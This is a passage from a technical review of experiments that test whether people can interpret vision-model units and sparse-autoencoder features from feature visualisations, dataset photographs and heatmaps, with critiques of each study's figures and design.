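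The 34% figure is not an estimate of how often people misread feature visualisations. Volunteers who believed that half the images contained a face had good reason to say "yes" when in doubt, and the practice probably encouraged them. *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, which used a similar task on nine people, says the training was mainly meant to make such detections more likely. A feature visualisation also differs from noise because the search put its patterns there to raise the activation. The findings on noise still suggest, though only by inference, that a viewer's confidence is poor evidence that what they see is in the image.

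People also differ in how readily they see something in an image. *You Don't See What I See* found that people with certain personality traits were more likely to see something in noisy images when nothing was there. Two viewers could therefore disagree about a visualisation because one needs less evidence to see something in it, so it makes sense to ask more than one person.

Warning viewers might also help, but how much probably depends on why people see false faces. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* contrasts two explanations. If people actively interpret an ambiguous picture as a face, they should need to look straight at it. If the illusion comes from an oversensitive face detector in the brain, it should also work at the edge of vision. The peripheral advantage reported in the title favours the second explanation. A warning might therefore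 not stop viewers from seeing a face in a visualisation, but it could still make them more careful about what they conclude from it.

### Choosing the nearest familiar word

Viewers usually describe what they see in short, common words. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed the labels an expert had written for 722 sparse autoencoder features from two language models. The labels averaged about three words, and only 235 different labels were used. 82.1% of the features had exactly the same label as at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, although the notes on some of them included differences such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages".

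McCann calculates that someone who knew only a feature's label would, on average, be about as uncertain which feature it described as if choosing among seven equally likely ones. The expert's labels may still have been correct. Some repetition is likely, because features in different layers can respond to the same thing and many of the labelled features concern the same area of grammar. But a reader would be mistaken to treat "plural nouns" as a complete description of what a feature responds to.

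McCann suggests testing whether a label separates a feature from its nearest neighbours. A judge sees two texts, one that activates only this feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and uses the label to decide which is which. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about 50% of the time. The same test would work for images, where the label "dog" might predict the responses of hundreds of units in Inception V1 fairly well without helping anyone tell those units apart.

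Language models now often write the descriptions of other language models' features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes Anthropic's procedure, in which a model gets samples of text that activate a feature and writes a description. The model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other samples, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The title alludes to a label that sounds right but doesn't cover everything the feature responds to. "Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters, so a description based on meaning could miss a pattern in the spelling.

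In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error "missed syntax". Their system brings people back into the process by showing them several descriptions of each feature, generated independently by language models, along with test scores. It treats agreement between the descriptions as a sign of reliability, because there are no correct answers to check them against. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may agree only because they share biases. People who all see a face in a visualisation could also agree for that reason.

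### Confirming an expectation

Viewers usually have expectations about a visualisation. They may know that the network classifies animals, or that the unit is in a layer with the published caption "objects". *I see moving people* describes an experiment on the effect of such expectations. Participants watched moving points of light and decided whether the points showed a person walking. The researchers told one group that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other group that 25% did. The true figure was 50% for both groups, and the remaining displays showed a scrambled walker. According to the study's subtitle, expectations drove detection in the noisy displays.

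Relying on an expectation can be reasonable. Suppose a display is so noisy that it gives no information. Someone who believes the 75% figure will expect to be right most often by always saying "yes", while someone who believes the 25% figure will expect the same from always saying "no". Their answers differ only because the researchers told them different figures.

"Dog" is a reasonable guess for a feature in a late layer of Inception V1, even without a picture. A viewer shown a blurry image from that layer could guess "dog" and would often be right, so they may not notice how little the image contributed to the guess.

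### What pattern recognition is good for

The same habits also produce useful ideas. Nobody could list every property that an image might have and test each one, but a viewer can suggest a few promising ones within seconds. Someone had to know about abbreviations, Spanish and typing errors to recognise that "i.e.", "ejemplo" and "exmaple" belong together. The resulting interpretation of the Pythia neuron led to definite predictions about other phrases. A wrong idea does little harm if someone tests it before relying on it.

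When people see a face that isn't there, a machine may sometimes be responding to the same features. *Faces in Places* tested this with the Viola–Jones algorithm, an older face detection method that is not a neural network. The researchers paired places in videos where the algorithm had wrongly detected a face with similar places that it had correctly rejected. Eight people saw each pair for 20 milliseconds and had to look towards the face. They chose the algorithm's false detections 55.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and all eight chose them more often than not. The overlap between human and machine errors was small but statistically significant.

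## Tests in which people predict a unit's response

Several researchers have tested whether people who see a unit's images can predict its activation on new photographs, because a viewer's confidence is poor evidence that an interpretation is right. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used the 2017 method, which newer methods have tried to improve on. They still matter because they tested hidden units, which have no category name to reveal the answer.

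### One trial

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on hidden units. A participant sees 18 reference images on a screen, either all synthetic or all photographs from ImageNet. The nine on the right strongly activate one channel of Inception V1, and the nine on the left make its value as low as possible.

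Two more photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One activates the channel strongly, and the other produces one of its lowest values. The participant decides which of them belongs with the images on the right and clicks a number beneath it, from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident). The screen then shows the correct answer. There is no time limit, and participants don't have to describe what the channel detects. The researchers described the images on the right as a computer program's "favorite images" to participants who knew nothing about neural networks.

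### What the participants got right

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks did the task for 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% (±4 percentage points) of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% (±2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. With no reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

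Lucky guesses inflate both scores. If someone knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is

c = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2c − 1

Under this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. These figures are rough, because participants often have a hunch that is better than a guess.

Borowski and colleagues then varied the number of reference images in a second experiment with 23 people and 80 channels. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the first experiment online with 260 people, using only one of the four types of channel.

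| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Online, 260 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 65% | 84% |
| Second, 23 people | 1 strongest | 64% | 73% |

The abstract of the original paper gives 65% instead of 64% for a single synthetic image. A far more important difference is that accuracy with synthetic images fell from 82% in the first experiment to 72% and then 65% in later ones, on nearly the same task. The best-known figure is the highest of these three. The experiments used different channels, participants and numbers of trials per person, so the cause of the drop is unclear. People did better with photographs in all three experiments, and by a wider margin in the later two than in the first.

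Expertise made no significant difference (p = 0.44). With only 10 experts and 13 other people, the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage, but there was no clear trend among the experts either. With synthetic images, those who had used feature visualisations did worse than the other experts in the first experiment and better in the second. Because the task was quick matching, the result does not contradict Olah and colleagues' claim that someone can come to understand a neuron by studying it for a long time with several methods.

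Choosing channels whose visualisations looked easy to interpret did not help much either. The first experiment included nine such channels, most of them from a selection that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had published, and 36 random ones. Scores were slightly higher for the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or for photographs (p = 0.59). A small effect appeared only when the researchers pooled both kinds of image (p = 0.035). This suggests that published visualisations are not far better than the rest, and that a readable picture is only weak evidence that people will predict the unit well.

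Participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings varied widely and averaged near the middle of the scale. A few participants called the images exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought.

Some channels were hard with one kind of reference image but not the other. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs, while for another it was the other way round. The easiest channels seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. But Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and could not explain how the participants had done it. A correct choice therefore doesn't imply that the participant had an interpretation of the channel that anyone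 could put into words.

The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers stopped the search once an image activated a channel as strongly as the photographs did. These weaker images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so the synthetic images become readable only at activations far above those that photographs produce.

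### Why these scores are an upper bound

The researchers made the task easy because they wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve with the images. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how much each one activated the channel, then always took the strong query image from the top 110 and the weak one from the bottom 20. People who use visualisations to understand a network usually care about the tens of thousands of photographs in between.

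Easy query images can't distinguish between competing interpretations of a unit. If one image shows a dog and the other a bridge, a participant will pick the dog whether they think unit 143 detects dogs' heads or fur.

Participants can also answer correctly by elimination. Some reported that when they could match the weak query image to the reference images on the left, the other choice was trivial. The researchers measured each channel's value before the network sets negative values to zero, so the images on the left show what drives a channel furthest below zero. Later layers receive zero whether the value was slightly or very negative. A participant could therefore answer correctly by using a difference that has no effect on the rest of the network. Colin and colleagues reported in 2026 that this test design inflates scores.

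A forced choice also tests only whether people can tell which of two pictures activates a unit more. The late unit and the early unit respond very differently to a picture half full of fur, but both respond more when there is more fur. Someone who knew only this could order any two pictures correctly for either unit without knowing how strongly the unit responds to most of them.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people with harder query images on two versions of ResNet50. They kept the reference images at the extremes but took the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations. When the references were photographs, even the small move to the 99th percentile sharply reduced accuracy. When the references were synthetic, harder query images brought accuracy close to guessing. Units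 that people found easy with extreme query images did not reliably stay easy with harder ones.

The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair, since a unit might respond to one kind of thing at its highest activations and to another at slightly lower ones. They found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very high values, and concluded that the harder images should belong to the same regime. But a distribution of activations doesn't show what the photographs depict. The activations for the cats and cars that unit 55 responds to could easily form one smooth curve. Some participants may therefore have had a correct but incomplete idea of a unit. They still could not predict its response to photographs that activated it more than almost all others did, which is a serious problem for any claim such as "this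 unit detects X".

Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, also set out to find an upper bound on how much people could get out of visualisations, but their participants had to match five sets of dataset examples instead of choosing between two photographs. If each set has one correct partner among five, random matching gets one in five right on average, compared with one in two for the forced choice. The conclusion in the title is unfavourable to visualisations even though the experiment aimed for an upper bound.

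### Whether synthetic images show causes

Defenders of synthetic images can object that the first experiments favoured photographs. The causal argument for synthetic images is that they leave out features that merely occur alongside the one the unit responds to, but a test on unaltered photographs barely measures this advantage. If a unit responds to feathers, for example, the query image that strongly activates it probably shows a beak too, so a participant who wrongly thinks the unit detects beaks will still choose that image.

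Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want explanations of how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a fair answer for pure prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the unit would respond if the beak were missing. Testing that requires changing the photograph. According to the web page for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, comments from Chris Olah and others on the first paper led to such an experiment.

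Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Each square was 90 pixels wide (40% of the image's width) and filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. A program tried every position and chose the two that left the activation lowest and highest. Participants saw both copies and had to choose the one that activated the channel more. To do this well, they had to work out what the reference images had in common, then find it in the photograph.

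The experiment covered 18 channels of Inception V1. Each of its five conditions had 50 online participants, who differed only in the reference images they saw:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs in which everything was blurred except the square that mattered most to the channel
- no reference images.

Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images (±4 points), and 66% or 67% of the time with each of the other three kinds of reference image. Without reference images, they were right 60% of the time, and this was the only condition that differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images therefore helped by about seven points, but photographs helped just as much.

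The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, but its results section gives 67%. The paper does not explain the difference. The abstract on the project's web page also gives 67%, so the 68% is probably a rounding error or left over from an earlier draft. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

Careless participants do not explain the low scores. The experiment's two first authors also answered every trial, in all five conditions, and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. They had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly, so they were probably as well prepared as anyone could be.

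People did well above chance without reference images because the photographs themselves contain clues. The researchers tested simple strategies that ignore the channel. Always choosing the copy in which more of the main object was visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area, such as a patch of blue sky. Both strategies came within four percentage points of the accuracy of people who were shown nine images of what the channel responds to.

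The first of them relied on three of the authors judging which object was the main one. About a third of the trials had no clear answer, and the 63% counts those as guesses. When the researchers used the three judges' majority vote instead, the score rose to 70%, higher than any group of online participants achieved. This isn't an even comparison, because majority votes usually beat individuals, but it shows how much of the task a person could do without learning anything about the channel.

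Participants who saw the synthetic images also agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. No pairing of groups averaged more than 0.40. The researchers suggest that people draw more consistent information from photographs because photographs are familiar.

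These scores can't be compared directly with the 82% and 92% of the earlier test, in which one query image activated the channel strongly and the other hardly at all or negatively. In this test both query images were versions of the same photograph, and in some trials the two squares had quite similar effects. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference between the two activations. It also varied greatly between channels. Participants did worse than chance on one channel and very well on another, whose images all seemed to contain yellow and black.

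A more serious limitation is that the square covers about a sixth of the image, enough to hide a dog's eyes and much of the fur around them. For unit 143, no placement of the square on a dog's face would reliably separate the two readings. One square also could not remove a texture that fills the frame. The researchers acknowledge that the square's fixed shape and size limit how precisely it can cover the relevant part of an image. Their result is therefore good evidence that synthetic images are no better than photographs for finding the important region of a picture. The original claim, however, was that synthetic images help people separate two properties in the same region, and the result is weaker evidence about that. Painting out only the eyes, or only the fur, would have tested this claim more directly.

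### Nine networks

The first forced-choice experiments and the test with covered squares used only Inception V1, a small network by later standards. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, for two reasons. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on properties that people also use. A larger network also has more units, so it has less need to store several features in one unit.

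Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with the original forced-choice task, using 767 units from nine networks that ranged in size from Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

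People's accuracy was around 80% for every network when the references were photographs, and most differences between networks were not significant. People did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on Inception V1. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately, or whose decisions were more like people's, were no easier to interpret. People were less accurate with synthetic images than with photographs for every network tested, and their accuracy with synthetic images tended to be lower for networks that were better at classification.

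The researchers chose the number of units so that they could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between networks, which they regarded as large enough to matter in practice. They could have missed smaller differences. They also could not include the largest vision models of the time. The largest network they tested had 89 million weights, which is a modest size for drawing conclusions about scale.

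With synthetic images, participants did substantially better for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet50, and better than for any other network except Inception V1. This fits the explanation that part of the noise in visualisations comes from a network's sensitivity to detail that people barely notice. Photographs helped far more than synthetic images, even for the resistant network.

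The synthetic results for the other networks may partly reflect how the images were made. Researchers had tuned the 2017 recipe mostly on Inception V1, and its settings did not transfer well. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore used a program to set how strongly each unit's images were pushed to differ from one another. The program searched for the strongest push at which the images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph did. This treats all networks alike, but a strong push can also fill the images with things that the unit ignores, which makes them harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues left vision transformers out of this part of the study because the available method relied on adding large-scale noise, which they thought amounted to a random search.

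A unit's depth in the network usually did not predict how well people understood it. The exceptions were the two networks trained on captioned images, where later layers were easier to understand than early ones. The correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.39 for the convolutional network and 0.64 for the transformer. Training on much more data may have made later layers clearer and early ones less clear, a change that would not show in the overall averages.

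### Doing without participants

Such experiments are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing each of Inception V1's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop a program that estimates how well people would predict a unit's response. With such a program, researchers could score every unit in a network, or even train networks to score well.

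Their first attempts to predict which units people would find easier failed. They expected people to do better on units that respond in one small area of an image than on units whose response is spread out, but found no reliable relation. They also expected units that respond to few images to be easier, because whatever activates them should be more specific, but found no meaningful relation.

A program trained on these responses would also give high scores to units that make the task easy. If people succeed on easy query images by spotting a shared category or eliminating the odd one out, optimising a network for high predicted scores could produce units whose most and least activating images are easy to tell apart, but whose intermediate activations are no easier to understand. People's responses to the harder query images would make a better target for optimisation.

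### Why keep synthetic images if photographs do better?

Researchers who interpret a visualisation commonly check their reading against dataset examples. In an online discussion, one critic of the field asked why they shouldn't use the examples alone. Somebody replied with the 2017 article's argument that the top photographs for several units can look much the same, while optimised images show that each unit responds to a different aspect of them. The critic accepted that this was useful, and had never heard anyone claim that synthetic images were better on their own, only that people should use the two together. But the critic thought that tests on concrete tasks would have made a much stronger case than intuition did.

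AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and lists feature visualisations among findings of which "none have stood the test of time". That is too harsh a summary of these experiments, since people shown synthetic images did better than people shown no images in both kinds of test. But the experiments undermine the idea that a synthetic image is a more precise substitute for photographs.

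In these experiments, the condition with five photographs and four synthetic images came closest to testing the two together. Zimmermann and colleagues included it because the combination might offer the precision of synthetic images and the familiarity of photographs, but participants did no better with it than with photographs alone. Colin and colleagues later found that replacing four of the nine photographs on each side with MACO images made participants worse at the original kind of task.

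In both studies, however, each synthetic image replaced a photograph. In practice, someone who uses both keeps all the photographs and adds the synthetic images. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare nine photographs alone with the same nine plus some synthetic images, preferably on units whose top photographs can be interpreted in two ways.

These experiments also could not test whether synthetic images help people recognise a feature that no photograph in the dataset contains, because every query image was an ImageNet photograph, with or without a square on it. For example, someone might secretly train a network to respond to an unusual sticker. Searching the photographs would not reveal the sticker, but activation maximisation might produce a picture of it, because it isn't restricted to existing photographs.

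## Tests in which people point to a feature or name it

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how much ruling out the wrong photograph helps people in a forced choice. They then replaced the forced choice with two tests that don't present a wrong option to rule out.

### Right answers without useful references

The control experiment used the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, two of the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. The replacements show almost nothing about what activates the unit, so anyone who relied on them would be right half the time.

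The weakly activating references remained, and they were enough to help. In one example trial, they make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, which determines the choice.

With the uninformative references, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50, and 46 participants in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32. Both figures are significantly above 50%, and elimination helped more with ResNet-50. The table compares these figures with the networks' original scores.

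| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative references | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 has higher raw scores than ViT-B/32, but lower scores once the second row is subtracted from the first. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this test can't be used to compare networks.

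The control experiment is good evidence against the old ranking but only weak evidence for the opposite one. People could improve on the baseline by at most 40 points for ResNet-50, compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. If each difference is divided by the possible gain, as in the last row, the two networks are practically level. Given the numbers of trials, the 3.4-point gap between the differences also has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, even if every trial counts as independent.

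### Scoring a click

For the new tests, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the final representation of each of six vision transformers. To find features that matter to a model's decisions, they took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph, they kept the three features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, leaving out any feature active in more than 10% of image patches. Each model therefore had 1,677 trials, which covered between 545 and 1,305 different features depending on the model.

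Most features therefore appeared in only one or a few trials. A pilot on 80 neurons had shown that adding more units stabilises a model's average score faster than collecting more answers about each unit. The design suits comparisons between models but gives little information about any single feature.

The three hints about each feature were a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs, and their heatmaps. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In the click test, participants then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be.

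The score depends on the new photograph's own heatmap, which the participants did not see. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score s is

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in a small area, so 70% of the pixels lie at or below the average and m is 0.7. A click on a pixel with p = 0.91 then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85, and a click on one with p = 0.35 scores 0.25. On a more diffuse heatmap with m = 0.5, a click with p = 0.91 would score 0.91. A model's localizability is its median score, given as a percentage.

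They describe 0.5 as chance, and Colin and colleagues wrote in the paper's first version that random clicks would score 0.5 on average for any feature. That is true only when m is 0.5. When m is 0.7, 70% of random clicks fall in the lower part and average 0.25, while the rest average 0.75, so the overall average is 0.40. The current version omits this claim. The error works against features active in small areas, so it can't explain why such features did well.

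People's habit of looking at the main object is a bigger concern. Each feature was important for classifying the photograph where people had to find it, so it was probably often on the main object. A participant who ignored the hints and always clicked the middle of that object might score well above 0.5, much as favouring the main object helped people in the test with covered squares. Colin and colleagues could have measured this effect with uninformative hints, as they did for the forced choice, but they report no such control for the click test.

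### Scoring a description

In the other test, participants saw the same three hints, wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers chose about 300 features per model, spread evenly from the lowest click scores to the highest. They scored the descriptions in two ways.

Plausibility measures how well a description fits the photographs. The researchers cut a 96 × 96 pixel square around the most active point in each of the nine photographs, and used CLIP to score how well the description matched each square. Scores ran from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19.

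Specific descriptions score higher than general ones on the small squares. For one feature, CLIP gave both "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" a score of 0.31 on whole photographs, but on the squares it gave the longer description 0.29 and the shorter one 0.26.

Agreement measures whether different people describe a feature in similar ways. A second network, which represents sentences by their meaning, compared every pair of descriptions of the same feature.

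### Six models

The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed a practice session and attention checks and met a limit on completion time. Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned from labelled categories. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All the models except ViT-S are similar in size.

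| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than each of the four foundation models in both tests, and Colin and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant. They suggest that some of the foundation models' ability may come from "superhuman" features that people can't readily make sense of. But in the click test, the smaller supervised model, ViT-S, was less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3. The first version of the paper said that the foundation models fell below both supervised models. The current version mostly limits the claim to ViT-B, the supervised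 model of matching size.

ViT-B's lead also depends on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, HSIC, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but DINOv3 and CLIP followed closely with 72.4 and 72.2, and ViT-S dropped to fourth with 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom, so their low scores are better established than ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP.

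The tests may also have favoured the supervised models. The images used to train the autoencoders, the nine photographs and the photographs that people clicked on all came from ImageNet. The supervised models' features also came from the layer just before the category scores. They might be unusually easy to name and find because they are so close to a list of named categories. Other kinds of images, or earlier layers, could give a different result.

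Random variation between autoencoders seems a less likely explanation. The researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model and looked for features with a reasonably close match between the two. Depending on the model, 50% to 84% of features had one. Counting only those features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the other four.

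### Confident misreading

Confidence ratings let the researchers distinguish ambiguity from confident misreading. People tend to describe an ambiguous feature in different ways and say they are unsure. Confident misreadings, in which people feel sure of descriptions that fit the photographs badly, are more dangerous in practice because nothing prompts the viewer to check.

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but these features had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. SigLIP's features scored about as badly in the click test, but people were least confident about them.

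The six confidence averages span only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the lead over ViT-B is only 0.07, so DINOv2's first place means little. More importantly, confidence did not fall where performance did. People's clicks scored 15 points lower for DINOv2 than for ViT-B, yet people describing DINOv2's features felt just as sure.

The click scores and the confidence ratings come from separate experiments, so we can't tell from them whether people who felt sure clicked in the wrong place. The descriptions are more direct evidence, because the same person wrote and rated each one. DINOv2's descriptions fitted the photographs less well than ViT-B's, but still better than chance. Their median plausibility was 0.069 above the chance level of 0.19, compared with 0.083 above it for ViT-B's.

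Colin and colleagues report that confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). These figures presumably describe individual features, because the rank correlations across the table's six rows are 0.26 and −0.20. If so, a viewer's confidence slightly helps to predict which features they have described well, but it doesn't reliably predict which models have features that people understand.

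The researchers note that others have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations. If those judgements were based on how clear the features look, the confidence ratings may explain them. One possible cause, which the study did not test, is that a feature responds to an object together with much of its surroundings. Viewers would then see photographs of the same object and name it without hesitation. The name would be partly right, but a click on the object could miss the area where the feature is most active.

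### Small active areas

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that might explain why some models did better. The strongest candidate was locality, the degree to which a feature is active in a small part of the image. They measured it on the heatmaps with the Hoyer formula

H = (√n − S/E)/(√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, S is the sum of their values and E is the square root of the sum of their squares. A heatmap of four pixels with values 1, 0, 0 and 0 has S = 1 and E = 1, so H is 1. If all four values are 1, S is 4 and E is 2, so H is 0. With two active pixels, H is about 0.59.

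Across the six models, average locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). Viewers have something definite to look at when a feature is confined to a small area, but when it is diffuse they have to guess what several large regions have in common.

Some of this link may come from the method. RISE produced the heatmaps used to measure locality, the ones participants saw and the ones used to score their clicks. Someone who doesn't know what the feature is can still easily follow a bright spot in the same part of nine photographs. The correlation with agreement is harder to explain this way, because that score doesn't use heatmaps, although participants still saw them before they wrote. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relation between concentrated activation and forced-choice scores. Both results may be right, because that study compared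 single units and the forced choice doesn't require people to locate anything.

### Human categories and task performance

Another candidate was how similar a model's categories are to people's. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, gives the figures for each model. It uses collections of human answers to odd-one-out questions, in which people pick the image least like the other two. Coarse-grained questions compare quite different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass. Fine-grained questions concern details, such as how alike two species of butterfly are. The last two columns show how often each model's choices matched people's.

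| Model | Localizability | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Fine-grained match (%) | Coarse-grained match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |

The abstract covers only the click test, with 228 participants. Its scores and main test statistic match those in the longer paper, so it evidently reports the same data and is not independent confirmation.

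Localizability had a correlation of 0.84 with the coarse-grained match (p = 0.04) and a non-significant correlation of −0.41 with the fine-grained match. Colin and colleagues conclude that people understand features better when a model groups the world into the broad categories that people use. However, the fine-grained scores all lie within five points of one another, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

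The longer paper reports its figures as Spearman (rank) correlations, but the scores in the table give 0.84 only as a Pearson correlation. The rank correlation is 0.77, and with six models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. A second set of coarse-grained judgements gave a weaker correlation of 0.71, which was not significant. The link with human categories is therefore tentative.

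The locality result is better supported. The paper reports correlations between 11 properties and three measures of interpretability, so we would expect one or two of the 33 to look significant even if none of the properties mattered. Locality's correlation with plausibility is strong enough to remain significant after a strict correction for the number of correlations, but its correlations with localizability and agreement are not.

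Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of the three tasks tested. Colin and colleagues infer that greater ability does not explain the gap in interpretability between supervised and foundation models. But with only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. For classifying ImageNet photographs and dividing images into labelled regions, all six correlations were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. Correlations were near zero only for the third task, deciding which patches belong to the same object. The results therefore leave open whether better performance comes with lower interpretability.

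Changing a model can provide stronger evidence than comparing different ones. Colin, Oliver and Serre (*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, 2026) gave 119 people the click test on DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on fine-grained human judgements. The further training raised DINOv2's localizability from 71.2 to 86.8, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

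This seems to conflict with the six-model comparison, where the fine-grained match did not help. Locality could explain both results. By visual inspection, the retrained model's features were active in much smaller areas, and the researchers describe them as visually less rich. The human judgements may have helped by making the features more local rather than more human-like. In this one case, clearer features came with lower accuracy, which is another reason not to dismiss a trade-off between clarity and accuracy.

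In this smaller experiment, DINOv3's score of 78.1 was not significantly higher than DINOv2's. This weakens the longer paper's suggestion that DINOv3's training, which explicitly promotes local features, may partly close the gap with supervised models.

### Three hints and an automatic judge

Every participant saw all three hints together, so the scores can't isolate the synthetic image's contribution. Many people may have looked mainly at the heatmaps, which mark the active areas directly. Removing the synthetic image for half of the participants would measure its effect. Without that comparison, even ViT-B's score of 86 is not evidence that people can interpret feature visualisations.

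Colin and colleagues acknowledge that a network used to score descriptions has its own biases and can't directly establish whether a description captures the feature. Their scoring network, CLIP, also scored descriptions of its own features. When they rescored the descriptions with six other networks, ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last. But CLIP, which had the best plausibility of the foundation models under its own scoring, fell behind both DINO models when a network called BLIP did the scoring.

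Neither test checks whether a person has identified the property that causes the activation. Someone who mistook a fur detector like unit 143 for a dog's-head detector could click on a head and still hit fur that activates the unit. Their name for the feature, "dog's head", would also fit any small squares that showed heads.

### An earlier test with synthetic images alone

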